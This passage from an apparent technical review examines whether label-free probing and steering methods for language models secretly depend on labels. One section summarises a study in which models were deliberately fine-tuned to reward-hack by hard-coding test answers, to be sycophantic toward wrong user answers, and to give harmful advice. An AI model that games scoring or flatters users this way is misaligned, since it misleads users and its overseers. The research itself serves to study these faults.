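This changes if the model represents correctness more strongly than agreement. If $t$ is twice as long as $m$, the same calculation gives $-6.4 + 4 = -2.4$, and the probe picks the correct response on every question even though 30% of its labels were wrong. In general, the probe does this when $(2q-1)\|t\|^2 > \|m\|^2$, which at $q = 0.7$ requires $t$ to be at least about 1.6 times as long as $m$. So noisy majority labels can still produce a good direction if the model has a strong correctness feature that the label errors don't affect.

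*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* reports that correct-minus-wrong vectors reverse when the model prefers the wrong answer, which is some evidence that agreement is often the larger feature. In the notation used here, the vector is $2t + 2m$ when the model prefers the correct answer and $2t - 2m$ when it prefers the wrong one. The inner product of these two vectors is $4(\|t\|^2 - \|m\|^2)$, which is negative only if $m$ is longer than $t$.

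The derivation makes two simplifications. The activation for one response cannot encode the other samples, so $m$ has to stand for something the model can represent while writing a single response, such as the probability of its answer. The derivation also assumes that $t$ marks the correct response on every question. A model that has learned a misconception may have no such feature for that question, or may represent the misconception as true. In that case, the errors in the labels match errors in the activations, and a longer $t$ doesn't help.

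Discarding questions with low agreement helps up to a point. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model strongly prefers the right answer on 600 and a wrong answer on 100. It is nearly undecided on the other 300, where the majority answer is right half the time. Over all 1,000 questions, $q$ is 0.75 and correctness keeps 50% of its weight. Without the 300 undecided questions, $q$ rises to 0.86 and the weight to 71%. The 100 wrong labels that remain are all errors the model makes consistently.

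Steering with $m$ would push a model towards the answers it already prefers. If the majority answer has a probability of 0.6 on every question and is right on 70% of them, a single response is right $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 54\%$ of the time. A vector that made the model always give its majority answer would raise overall accuracy to 70%, but on the 30% of questions where the majority answer is wrong, accuracy would fall from 40% to zero.

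### Whether activations separate confident errors from correct answers

A direction can correct a model's confident errors only if the activations for those errors differ from those for equally confident correct answers. The closest recent evidence is about confidence that a model states in words.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They had each model answer every question 50 times and computed the fraction of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this fraction from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

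A separate prompt asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without solving the problem, and a probe trained on those activations predicted the rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between this probe's direction and the accuracy probe's direction was below 0.04 at every layer. Two random vectors with 3,584 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the confidence direction gives almost no information about the accuracy direction. With ten directions for each property, the average angle between the two sets was between 76° and 80°, compared with about 79° for random sets.

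The confidence and accuracy directions, extracted as differences of means, were related, but the relation depended on the prompt. Their cosine reached $+0.26$ when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as $-0.63$ when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. If a designer used the combined prompt and sorted samples by stated confidence in the hope of finding competence, the resulting direction would point partly away from accuracy.

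Miao and Ungar also built a steering vector from stated confidence. They asked each question with 11 notes that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over questions. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence rating was 45.3% without steering, 18.2% with the vector subtracted at a strength of 0.75, and 85.8% with it added at the same strength. Vectors built only from MATH also moved ratings on the other datasets, though much less in Qwen than in the other two models. The vector clearly controls stated confidence, but it did not improve the answers. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, accuracy fell further the more the vector changed the rating.

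Miao and Ungar's solution combines the accuracy and stated-confidence directions. For each question, the accuracy probe predicts how often the model will be right, and the pipeline chooses a steering strength that moves the stated confidence to that level. On MATH, this reduced expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for good confidence statements but don't use it. However, they found that information with a probe trained on correctness labels, and sorting by stated confidence alone would have produced the stated-confidence direction instead.

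The results are only indirect evidence about confident errors. A question that the model answers 50 times with the same wrong answer has an accuracy of zero, and so does a question with 50 different wrong answers. The probe could predict low accuracy well by detecting questions on which the model is uncertain, and still miss those on which it is consistently wrong. Its input is also an activation that is the same for all samples of a question, so it can't show whether correct and wrong responses to the same question differ internally. A direct test would compare right and wrong answers on which the samples agree equally often.

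Confident errors seem to be common when confidence means the probability of the final answer. On MATH, that probability differed from actual accuracy by 68 to 75 percentage points in the three models. This suggests that the models were nearly certain of many wrong answers, perhaps because the written working almost completely determines the final answer. The corresponding error for majority voting in Oh and Lee's experiments was about 8 points. The models and prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that agreement between separately sampled solutions is a better measure of confidence than the probability of a single final answer.

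The Mistral-7B probes that stayed accurate despite Alice's implied opinions give some grounds for optimism. But the prompt caused the model's errors there, and the model could answer correctly without it. If an error comes from the model's training, the activations may contain no correct answer to recover.

### Training a misbehaving model on its own outputs

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests whether label-free training reinforces faults that a model already has. Consistency training makes a model agree with itself across samples, prompts or internal states. The study used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the experimenters first fine-tuned each model to misbehave in one of four ways:

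- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the answers to test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- A spurious cue: the model predicts a positive restaurant review whenever the text mentions "ambiance".
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. Its training data contained only correct user answers, which the model learned to confirm.

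The experimenters then had the misbehaving model generate new training data from held-out prompts, using five methods, and fine-tuned it on that data. The first method sampled three responses and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability. The second had a separate ranking model choose between responses from different decoding procedures. The third kept an answer only if the model gave an equivalent one in another format. The fourth had the model revise a draft, and the fifth had it score its own response and add the score to the text. Two other methods generated no new labels and instead trained the model to produce the same outputs, or the same activations, with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

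The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its counts by behaviour add up to 682, apparently because the total leaves out 80 of the 160 runs with the last two methods. The counts in the table cover all seven methods, while the average changes, in percentage points, cover only the five methods that generate data, on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Average rate before | Runs in which the rate fell | Average change |
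|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | $-1.8$ |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | $-9.1$ |
| Spurious cue | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | $-0.3$ |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | $+4.2$ |

Consistency training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs, but reduced sycophancy in only a quarter of runs. Selecting by log-probability, the method closest to sorting samples by confidence, reduced sycophancy in 4 of 27 runs.

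The study treats the 75% of runs in which the sycophancy rate didn't fall as increases, but these could include runs with no change. This could matter for models that already agreed with nearly every wrong answer.

The average increase also comes mostly from one model. Across the five data-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. If all five models count equally, it rose by an average of only about 0.5 points in the other three. The study concludes that instruction tuning protects against the effect, which may be true, but the comparison rests on one pair of models, and two of the other three were also base models.

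The largest reductions in reward hacking may partly reflect damage to the models. Training for equal activations reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55.2 points on average, and training for equal outputs reduced it by 48.5. But models trained in these two ways averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average, although the experimenters used only one random seed.

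### Whether selection causes the effect

The study derives a condition for when choosing the highest-scoring sample amplifies a behaviour. Let $S$ be the score of a response, let $M = 1$ if the response shows the behaviour, and define

$$\eta(s) = \Pr(M = 1 \mid S = s).$$

If $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, increasing $k$ can't make the behaviour less common in the best of $k$ independent samples. If $\eta$ never increases, a larger $k$ can't make the behaviour more common. Suppose half of the responses score high and half score low, and the behaviour occurs in 60% of the high-scoring ones and 40% of the low-scoring ones. A single random response shows it 50% of the time. The best of three is high-scoring unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight, so the rate becomes $0.875 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 57.5\%$.

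This condition did not explain most of the observed effects. When the experimenters divided responses into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehaviour usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. In a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56%. In the log-probability experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking fell by 17.1 points even with one candidate, when there was nothing to select. It fell by 19.5 points with four candidates and by 9.8 with sixteen.

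A control without selection fine-tuned the model on the single response produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which is similar to or better than most of the consistency methods. The study concludes that these reductions come mainly from training on the model's own outputs, which shifts the model towards a different distribution of responses. It acknowledges that a complete causal explanation is still missing.

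In the same control, sycophancy changed by $-0.7$ points on average, while four of the five data-generating methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8. The study therefore attributes the increase in sycophancy partly to scoring and selection. This explanation has several weaknesses:

- The relation between score and sycophancy was also nearly flat, so by the study's own condition selection should have had little effect.
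- Two of the four methods, revising a draft and adding a score, do not choose between candidates at all, and they produced the largest increases.
- In direct comparisons with the control, only one method had a significantly larger effect ($p = 0.042$).
- The control used the most probable tokens, while most of the other methods sampled at random.

According to the study, the difference between behaviours arises because sycophancy is coherent, with responses that follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking takes many forms. When models with 8 and 70 billion parameters responded to the same prompts, their responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the explanation, but the comparison measures differences between two models, not how stable a behaviour is within one model.

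### What carries over to directions

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* studies fine-tuning, and most of the effects it reports have no direct counterpart when a designer computes a difference of means. Fine-tuning trains the model on everything in the selected responses, including faults that every sample shares. Those faults cancel out when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. If a model agrees with the user in every sample, the resulting direction neither strengthens nor weakens that habit, except through features that overlap with it.

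The condition on $\eta$ still applies, because it concerns only how scores relate to behaviour before any training. If sycophantic responses score higher, they will be more common on the positive side, and the direction will contain sycophancy in proportion to the difference in frequency between the two sides. A nearly flat curve is less reassuring here than it is for selection. In the model where reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%, picking high-scoring responses could raise the rate by only a few points, but a contrast between the two extreme groups could contain a gap of 9 points. That gap would make up a large part of the direction if the intended property also differed by only 9 points.

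Methods that repeat the cycle or train a vector are closer to fine-tuning. In SIMS, for example, a fault that the first direction strengthens will appear more often in the next round's samples. Training bias vectors on majority votes rewards the answer the model already gives most often, which is wrong on questions with a negative margin.

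## Labels that return through the choice of sign, layer, strength and judge

After extracting a direction, a designer still has to decide which end is good, which layers to use, how strongly to steer, and who judges the result. Each decision can bring back the labels that the extraction avoided. A designer can use construction labels to sort the samples that produce the direction, selection labels to choose between versions of the method, and measurement labels to score the chosen version. A method without construction labels may still need selection labels, and then it can't work in a setting that has none.

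### Which end is true

The CCS loss does not specify whether a high score means "true" or "false", and neither does a principal component. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues followed this practice in their 2026 stress tests and chose the sign with the higher AUROC. Reversing a direction reverses its ranking of every true item against every false one, so an AUROC of $A$ becomes $1 - A$, and the reported value is

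$$\max(A,\, 1-A) = \tfrac12 + \left|A - \tfrac12\right|.$$

When labels are used to choose the sign, a direction with an AUROC of 0.35 is reported as 0.65. Without labels, the designer would have to guess the sign. A coin toss would give 0.65 or 0.35 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 for a direction that separates true from false almost perfectly.

Choosing a direction's sign with labels inflates AUROC most for weak directions. Suppose five random directions have AUROCs of 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. Their average is 0.50, but it rises to 0.58 after each sign is chosen with labels. Part of this increase is sampling noise, which a larger test set reduces. For scores unrelated to truth, the expected AUROC after choosing the sign is about 0.55 with 50 true and 50 false items, and about 0.51 with 500 of each. The rest remains even with a large test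 set, because a random direction usually has some real correlation with truth, positive or negative. A fair comparison therefore needs random directions whose signs are chosen the same way, and Canavan and colleagues include such a baseline.

The original CCS experiments scored CCS with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each test set, which slightly favoured it over the models' own outputs. An accuracy of 45% counted as 55% for CCS but stayed at 45% for a model answering in words, because its sign is fixed. Most test sets had 400 questions, on which this rule would raise the score for pure guessing to only about 52%, so it matters mainly where CCS was weak. The rule also hides cases where a direction reverses between datasets, even though no single sign would make such a direction usable on all of them.

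Burns and colleagues propose one way to set the sign without labels for the task. Joining a statement from each side of the probe with "and" should produce a false statement, so the side where these joint statements land should be the false one. This works only if the probe follows truth and also handles joint statements. They describe the method as possible in principle and did not use it in their main evaluation.

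The designer could also choose the sign that makes the probe agree more often with the model's own answers. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of questions with the correct sign, the model's answers are right on 40%, and their errors are independent. The probe and the model agree on $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$ of questions, so the designer would reverse the probe and get 20% accuracy. This method fails when most of the model's answers are wrong, which is when a truth probe would be most useful.

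Labels from an easier task can also be used to choose the sign. One of Canavan and colleagues' ensembles weights each probe by its AUROC on easy labelled statements, using a softmax with a temperature of 0.1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 gets $e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$ times the weight of one with 0.35, so probes that point the wrong way on the easy task have little influence. The sign is right only if it carries over to the hard task.

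The designer sets the sign of a difference of means by which group was meant to be better, so the sign is only as reliable as the sorting into groups. If majority labels are wrong more often than right, the correctness component points backwards. AntiPaSTO's training doesn't determine the sign, so the method needs a small validation set to choose it.

### Which layer, and how strongly

Canavan and colleagues read activations at the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified GSM8K problems. They needed labels to identify this layer. Together with the choice of sign, this gives the unsupervised probes help they would not have in use. Most of the failures are more convincing because they happened despite this help. The size of the drops is less certain, because the chosen layer may have done well on the unmodified problems partly by luck, which would exaggerate the loss when a distracting feature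 is added. The layer may also be a poor one for political statements. Neither problem affects the prompting methods, which don't use a layer.

Choosing the best layer on a small validation set can substantially overstate its accuracy. Suppose a model has 28 layers, a probe at each layer is truly 60% accurate, and the designer tests all of them on the same 100 labelled questions. The standard error of each accuracy estimate is 4.9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 70% on average on these questions, but 60% on new ones. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Testing the chosen layer on separate questions removes the inflation, but the designer still needed labels to choose it.

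Burns and colleagues made these choices without labels. They used the last layer by default, trained each probe ten times, and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally had the lower loss. However, choosing by lowest loss can select a salient but wrong feature, because features with larger differences tend to reach a lower loss.

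AlignEZ also selects layers without labels, using the length of the query's projection onto the selected directions. Adila and colleagues do not normalise this length. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide by the output's length because typical output sizes vary substantially across layers, which makes raw values hard to compare. AlignEZ's score may therefore favour layers with large outputs over layers where the query has more of the intended property.

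Strength can matter even more than the layer. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama-2-70B-Chat to resist jailbreaks, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 66.6% without steering, 78.9% at a strength of 1.0 and 57.7% at 2.0. Average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 51.8% without steering to 48.1% at 1.0 and 23.0% at 2.0. Doubling the strength from 1.0 to 2.0 therefore made the model less safe and less capable, and a designer would need some judgement of its outputs to notice the loss of safety.

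*Steer2Edit* converts steering vectors into permanent changes to a model's weights. Three numbers control how much the method edits attention heads and feed-forward neurons and how widely it spreads the edits. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers by search. They first tried five values of each, or 125 combinations, and discarded any that produced broken text on 20 simple prompts. They then searched a finer grid and ranked the settings by the target property on a held-out validation set. Ranking by truthfulness requires known answers, but ranking by reasoning length requires no labels because a program can count the tokens. Sun and colleagues do not present their method as label-free.

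A formula can set the strength instead. Activation-Steered Compression, which shortens a model's reasoning, calculates the largest strength that keeps the change in the model's output distribution within a fixed limit. When Sun and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the calculated strength had almost no effect. The average response length on MATH-500 problems rose from 6,675 tokens to 6,715, while their own edits reduced it to 4,045. They were testing a rival method on one model, and a looser limit might have worked better. But choosing a better limit would again require some way to judge the results.

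The number of training rounds raises the same issue. Zhu and colleagues recommend three rounds of SIMS because Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 11.89 after one round to 13.16 after two and 20.06 after three, then stayed roughly constant. A later user can adopt three rounds without labels, but the recommendation came from GPT-4o's judgments.

### AlignEZ against methods with labels

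In their main comparison, Adila and colleagues gave the tuning advantage to the two baselines rather than to AlignEZ. They fixed the number of layers AlignEZ edited at five for every model and task. The baselines were contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers selected attention heads. Both built their vectors from human preference data. Adila and colleagues chose the layers for both baselines using MT-Bench questions, which came from the same collection as most of the test questions.

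GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the unsteered model. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The averages for ITI and CAA below are calculated over the 16 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Combinations with a positive net win rate | Average net win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlignEZ | 87.5% | 7.2 |
| ITI with preference labels | 75.0% | 3.6 |
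| CAA with preference labels | 56.3% | 7.4 |

AlignEZ was the most consistent method, but its average was no higher than CAA's. CAA made the smallest model worse on all four tasks, and its average came mainly from three results between 31.0 and 44.2 on the two largest models. Consistency may matter more than a high average to someone who can't test the result before using it.

The comparison between AlignEZ and the labelled vectors does not isolate the effect of labels. AlignEZ samples responses to queries from the task, using keywords chosen for that task, while the labelled vectors came from a general set of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. A vector built from labelled mathematics answers might have done better in mathematics.

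Some test sets also seem to have been small. In mathematics and coding, AlignEZ won 31.8% and lost 20.5% of comparisons on the 12-billion-parameter model, which would be consistent with 14 wins and 9 losses in 44 questions. The net win rate of 11.3 percentage points would then have a standard error of about 11 points. The pattern over all 16 combinations is stronger evidence than any one of them, although all 16 depend on the same judge.

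Adila and colleagues also tested AlignEZ with two DeepSeek-R1 models on two sets of mathematics problems with known answers, so no judge was needed. Accuracy rose modestly, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. These gains are smaller than the net win rates from GPT-4's judgements, but the results don't conflict, because accuracy and win rate are different measures.

### How judges and reward models carry human preferences

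A reward model is usually trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, training fits a score $r$ so that

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that people prefer $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. When such a model sorts new samples, nobody labels those samples, but the sorting still applies what earlier labels taught it. If a reward model builds the contrast, construction depends on human preferences. If it only scores the finished system, as in Adila and colleagues' experiments on combining helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, measurement does.

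Comparing SIMS with SIMS-PR shows that using an external judge, PairRM, instead of the model's own ranking made little difference. The length-controlled win rate was 11.89 with PairRM and 12.28 with self-ranking after one round, and 20.12 and 20.42 after five. PairRM did help when there were only two responses per prompt, where it gave 14.21 and self-ranking gave 6.83. With ten responses, they gave 20.16 and 19.75. The gap is plausibly smaller because the best and worst of ten responses are easier to tell apart.

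The average score on eight standard benchmarks was 59.7 without steering, 62.0 when SIMS ranked responses with PairRM, and 62.5 when it used self-ranking. So SIMS does not seem to need an external judge if it samples enough responses. Human preferences may still enter through the model, because the model is prompted to judge which responses humans would prefer, and a model tuned on human feedback has already learned something about those preferences. This concern applies less to AlignEZ because its main experiments use base models.

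Zhu and colleagues' headline result needs more caution. They limited most responses to 128 tokens, and under that limit SIMS raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 2.86 to 20.06, but the plain win rate only from 3.35 to 5.93. The length-controlled rate is a regression estimate of how often a response would win if both answers were equally long. With one side cut off at 128 tokens, the regression may have to extrapolate a long way. At 2,048 tokens, the length-controlled gain was much smaller, from 20.63 to 26.35, and the plain rate rose from 21.80 to 23.69.

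Sorting the responses at random also raised the length-controlled rate, from 2.86 to 6.03 with 500 samples, so some of the gain doesn't depend on knowing which responses are better. Sorting them by the oracle's judgements raised the rate far more, so those judgements matter, but anyone who compared SIMS only with the unsteered model would attribute the whole improvement to them.

### Length, familiar text and the choice of judge

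A judge's slight preference for longer responses could produce a result as large as AlignEZ's average. If steered responses were always longer but no better, and the judge preferred the longer response 53.6% of the time, the net win rate would be $53.6 - 46.4 = 7.2$ points. There is no evidence that this happened, but Adila and colleagues report plain win rates, which cannot rule it out. Zhu and colleagues use a length-controlled rate because judges' preferences are known to depend on length. The direction of the bias can also differ between judges, as it did for the older and newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*.

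GPT-4o compared SIMS's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, so a preference for text that resembles the judge's own would lower the scores of both the steered and the unsteered model. AlignEZ's evaluation compares two versions of the same base model. In both evaluations, this bias would distort the measured gain only if steering made responses more or less similar to the judge's own. This is possible, because a polished, well-organised answer is closer to what GPT-4 would write. Each paper's main experiments rely on a single judge, so they can't show how large the effect is.

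A simple check is to replace the judge, as Sun and colleagues did for the labels behind their truthfulness vectors. QwQ-32B had labelled 408 responses as truthful or hallucinated, and Claude Opus 4.6 relabelled them using the same prompt. The two agreed on 342, or 83.8%. Most of the disagreements were over responses that only QwQ labelled truthful (55, compared with 11 that only Claude labelled truthful).

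Sun and colleagues then rebuilt the vectors from Claude's labels and edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct again with the same settings. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40.3% in the original model, 53.1% with QwQ's labels and 50.6% with Claude's. Average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 62.7% with QwQ's labels and rose to 66.3% with Claude's. QwQ's labels may have led to higher accuracy on TruthfulQA partly because the search had chosen the settings for those labels.

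The two judges' labels overlap enough to explain why both versions worked. By Claude's labels, 80% of the responses that QwQ accepted were truthful, compared with 8% of those it rejected. QwQ's contrast therefore kept about 72% of the full difference in truthfulness under Claude's labels. But if both judges mistake a cautious tone for truthfulness, both vectors will contain that tone. Sun and colleagues note that agreement between judges measures consistency rather than correctness, and that they tested only one alternative judge on one model.

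This experiment varied the construction labels. The final score came from the probabilities the model gave to truthful and false answers in TruthfulQA, so the experiment did not test how AlignEZ's or SIMS's results would change with another judge.

### Which uses of labels undermine the claim

The table shows where human judgements or known answers enter each method, including those stored in a reward model or another judge.

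| Method | Construction | Selection | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, Burns and colleagues | none | sign | known answers |
| CCS, Canavan and colleagues | none | sign and layer | known answers |
| AlignEZ | none | none for layers or strength | GPT-4, reward models, known answers |
| SIMS | PairRM | number of rounds, from judged results | GPT-4o, known answers |
| SIMS-PR | none | number of rounds, from judged results | GPT-4o, known answers |
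| AntiPaSTO | none | sign | value annotations |
| Steer2Edit for truthfulness | model judge | strength settings | known answers |

A method that uses labels in its construction cannot be called label-free. Labels used only to measure its results don't affect the claim, because a user can run the method without them. Whether labels used for selection count against the claim depends on whether a user could make the same choice without them. For example, a layer chosen on labelled mathematics problems and then used on political statements needs no political labels. The accurate description is then "no labels for the target task", and the evidence has to show that the choice transfers. Choosing the sign on the test set does not meet this standard, because a user with no labels for a new task could not repeat it.

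Labels can also enter when someone prepares the data. Burns and colleagues balanced the two classes in each dataset before training CCS, and calibrated the models' own outputs so that each answer appeared half of the time. Someone with only unlabelled questions could calibrate the outputs but could not balance the classes or know whether half was the right proportion.

A designer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best score is using that score for selection. Zhu and colleagues included a baseline that collected ten random samples and kept the one with the highest length-controlled win rate. It reached 11.69 with 2,000 samples, while plain random sorting had levelled off near 6. The baseline used no labelled responses, but it improved by selecting on the same score used to evaluate it.

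## What a labelled benchmark can show about use without labels

Designers choose a label-free method because the intended task has no labels, but they support it with results from tasks that have them. This leaves a gap in the evidence even when they use the labels only to measure the result.

### The argument from missing labels

The objection has four steps:

1. People want label-free methods for tasks on which nobody can supply reliable labels.
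2. The evidence for these methods is their accuracy on benchmarks, which one can calculate only where labels exist.
3. To conclude that a method will work on the unlabelled task, one has to assume that whatever made it succeed on the benchmark also holds there.
4. Checking this assumption directly would take labels for the unlabelled task, which nobody has.

An evaluation is circular when the only support for using a method without labels comes from results that depend on having labels. "Circular" is slightly too strong, because a benchmark result doesn't assume its own conclusion. A method can fail on a benchmark, which counts against it, but success doesn't test the assumption in step 3.

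A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share $s$ of the items in the intended task are of a kind that the benchmark lacks. If a method has accuracy $a$ on the kinds of item in the benchmark and an unknown accuracy $b$ on the others, its accuracy in use is

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,b.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$, this could be anything from 63% to 93%. A larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of $a$ but no information about $b$.

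### What may differ between the benchmark and the task

Canavan and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets often have no feature more salient than truth, while real datasets may have one that people can't detect. Human belief is especially hard to distinguish from truth on a benchmark. When people write the labels, "true" and "what a well-informed person would say" agree on almost every item, so a direction for either gets nearly the same score. The two differ on questions that people get wrong, which are the questions the method is for.

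The majority answer may also be right less often. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that drew 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B. Very frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong, but those of medium frequency were unreliable. A harder task would probably have more answers in that middle range. Accuracy can drop sharply even within mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 66.2% of samples correctly on MATH-500 but only 7.8% on LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems. Voting might improve on 7.8%, but the majority answer would probably still be wrong on most of those problems, and a direction built from mostly wrong majority answers can point away from correctness.

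Class balance is a third difference. Someone looking for malicious code will usually have mostly harmless examples, whereas benchmarks are often balanced. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of class balance with sequences of ten shell commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They used training sets with 50%, 99% and 100% safe sequences. At 99% and 100%, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of these sequences. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

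This dataset has its own confound. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could rank the sequences partly by authorship. Its accuracy against the labels would not show which feature it used.

Finally, a question that comes up in use may have no correct answer. Benchmark builders have to drop items that nobody can label, so the score doesn't measure how a method treats them. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested gave political opinions, for example, scores nearly as extreme as those for mathematical solutions.

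### Failures that stay silent

Many of these problems would lower accuracy, but a user needs labels to see that. Without them, the user sees only quantities such as the training loss, the model's confidence, and the agreement among its samples, all of which can look excellent when the method has found the wrong feature. For instance, an arbitrary rule can reach zero loss in CCS, and samples that all give the same wrong answer agree perfectly.

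Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failures. Their example is a method meant to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody can collect known cases to test it on, so people may not notice that it is inadequate until it fails catastrophically. They recommend evaluating methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. They apply the warning to their own benchmarks too, since a method could pass all of them and then meet a difficulty nobody foresaw.

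### The case for ordinary validation

The best reply is that validation generally works this way: we measure a method where the answer is known in order to trust it where the answer isn't. A hospital, for example, checks a blood test against biopsies and then uses it on patients who haven't had a biopsy. If a designer builds a direction without labels and then finds that it is 90% accurate, the labels didn't help produce that accuracy. And if the method succeeds on many different benchmarks, that should count as at least some evidence.

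Success across varied benchmarks is evidence that a method finds truth rather than whatever feature is most salient, but the strength of that evidence depends on what varies. If truth is the most salient feature in each of ten benchmarks, both hypotheses predict ten successes, and the results don't favour either. If each benchmark instead has an independent 20% chance of containing a more salient feature, the probability of ten successes under the salience hypothesis is only $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so the results favour the truth hypothesis by about nine to one. Ten sets of mathematics problems could be much closer to the first case than to the second.

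How much a labelled benchmark can show also depends on why the other data has no labels. If a company has 100,000 support conversations and no budget for annotation, the unlabelled conversations can be like a labelled sample from the same source. Ordinary validation is then enough, and the method saves money. Ordinary validation is also enough when the two sets differ only in ways the benchmarks already cover. But if labels are missing because people can't judge the answers, the unlabelled questions differ systematically from the labelled ones in the ways most likely to cause trouble. People's beliefs about the answers are less reliable, and the model's majority answer probably is too.

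Some benchmarks come closer to this harder case because their labels don't come from human judgement. In Wen and colleagues' test on blog posts, each blogger's gender was known, and the model judged it far better than human annotators did. This is evidence that a label-free method can go beyond what its users could check, but it comes from a task where the model already had the relevant ability and, apparently, no other feature was more salient.

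### A worked case: bias vectors trained by majority vote

Vakada and colleagues report their checks in unusual detail, so their work is a good test of these arguments. They train one bias vector per layer on majority-vote rewards. Their main runs use groups of 32 to 64 responses and last 200 steps. They report results from the last checkpoint, averaged over three random seeds for the trained models.

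Qwen2.5-7B went from 45.9% to 76.67% on MATH-500. Training and testing used the same 500 questions. This doesn't leak the answers, because the reward never uses them, and a user with 500 unlabelled questions could do the same. However, the score measures performance on questions the vectors have already adapted to.

A majority vote without any training scored 73.40%, so voting alone gained 27.5 of the 30.8 points. Training still has a practical advantage because the trained model needs one response per question instead of dozens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, the untrained model scored 56.0%, voting 65.53% and the trained vectors 79.50%.

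Vakada and colleagues then replaced the majority answers with the true ones and kept the rest of the recipe the same. They did this for both the vectors and full fine-tuning, which changes all 7.6 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model and trained part | Majority-vote reward | True-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias vectors | 76.67 | 75.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole model | 77.00 | 87.93 |
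| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, bias vectors | 79.50 | 77.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whole model | 83.80 | 85.13 |

For the bias vectors, true answers brought no clear benefit over majority answers. The difference on Qwen2.5-7B was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it is compatible with no difference. It is still doubtful that majority answers are as good as true ones, because true answers were worth 10.9 points in full fine-tuning. With about 100,000 parameters, the vectors may be too small to use the extra information. They may instead learn something that training with either reward would produce, such as a habit of working step by step and stating a clear final answer.

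The 10.9 points are also hard to interpret. In the labelled runs, the reward depended on the correct answers to the test questions, and a model with billions of trainable parameters may have memorised some of those answers. Only a comparison on new questions could separate the effect of memorisation from that of a better training signal, and Vakada and colleagues report such a comparison only for the vectors trained on majority votes.

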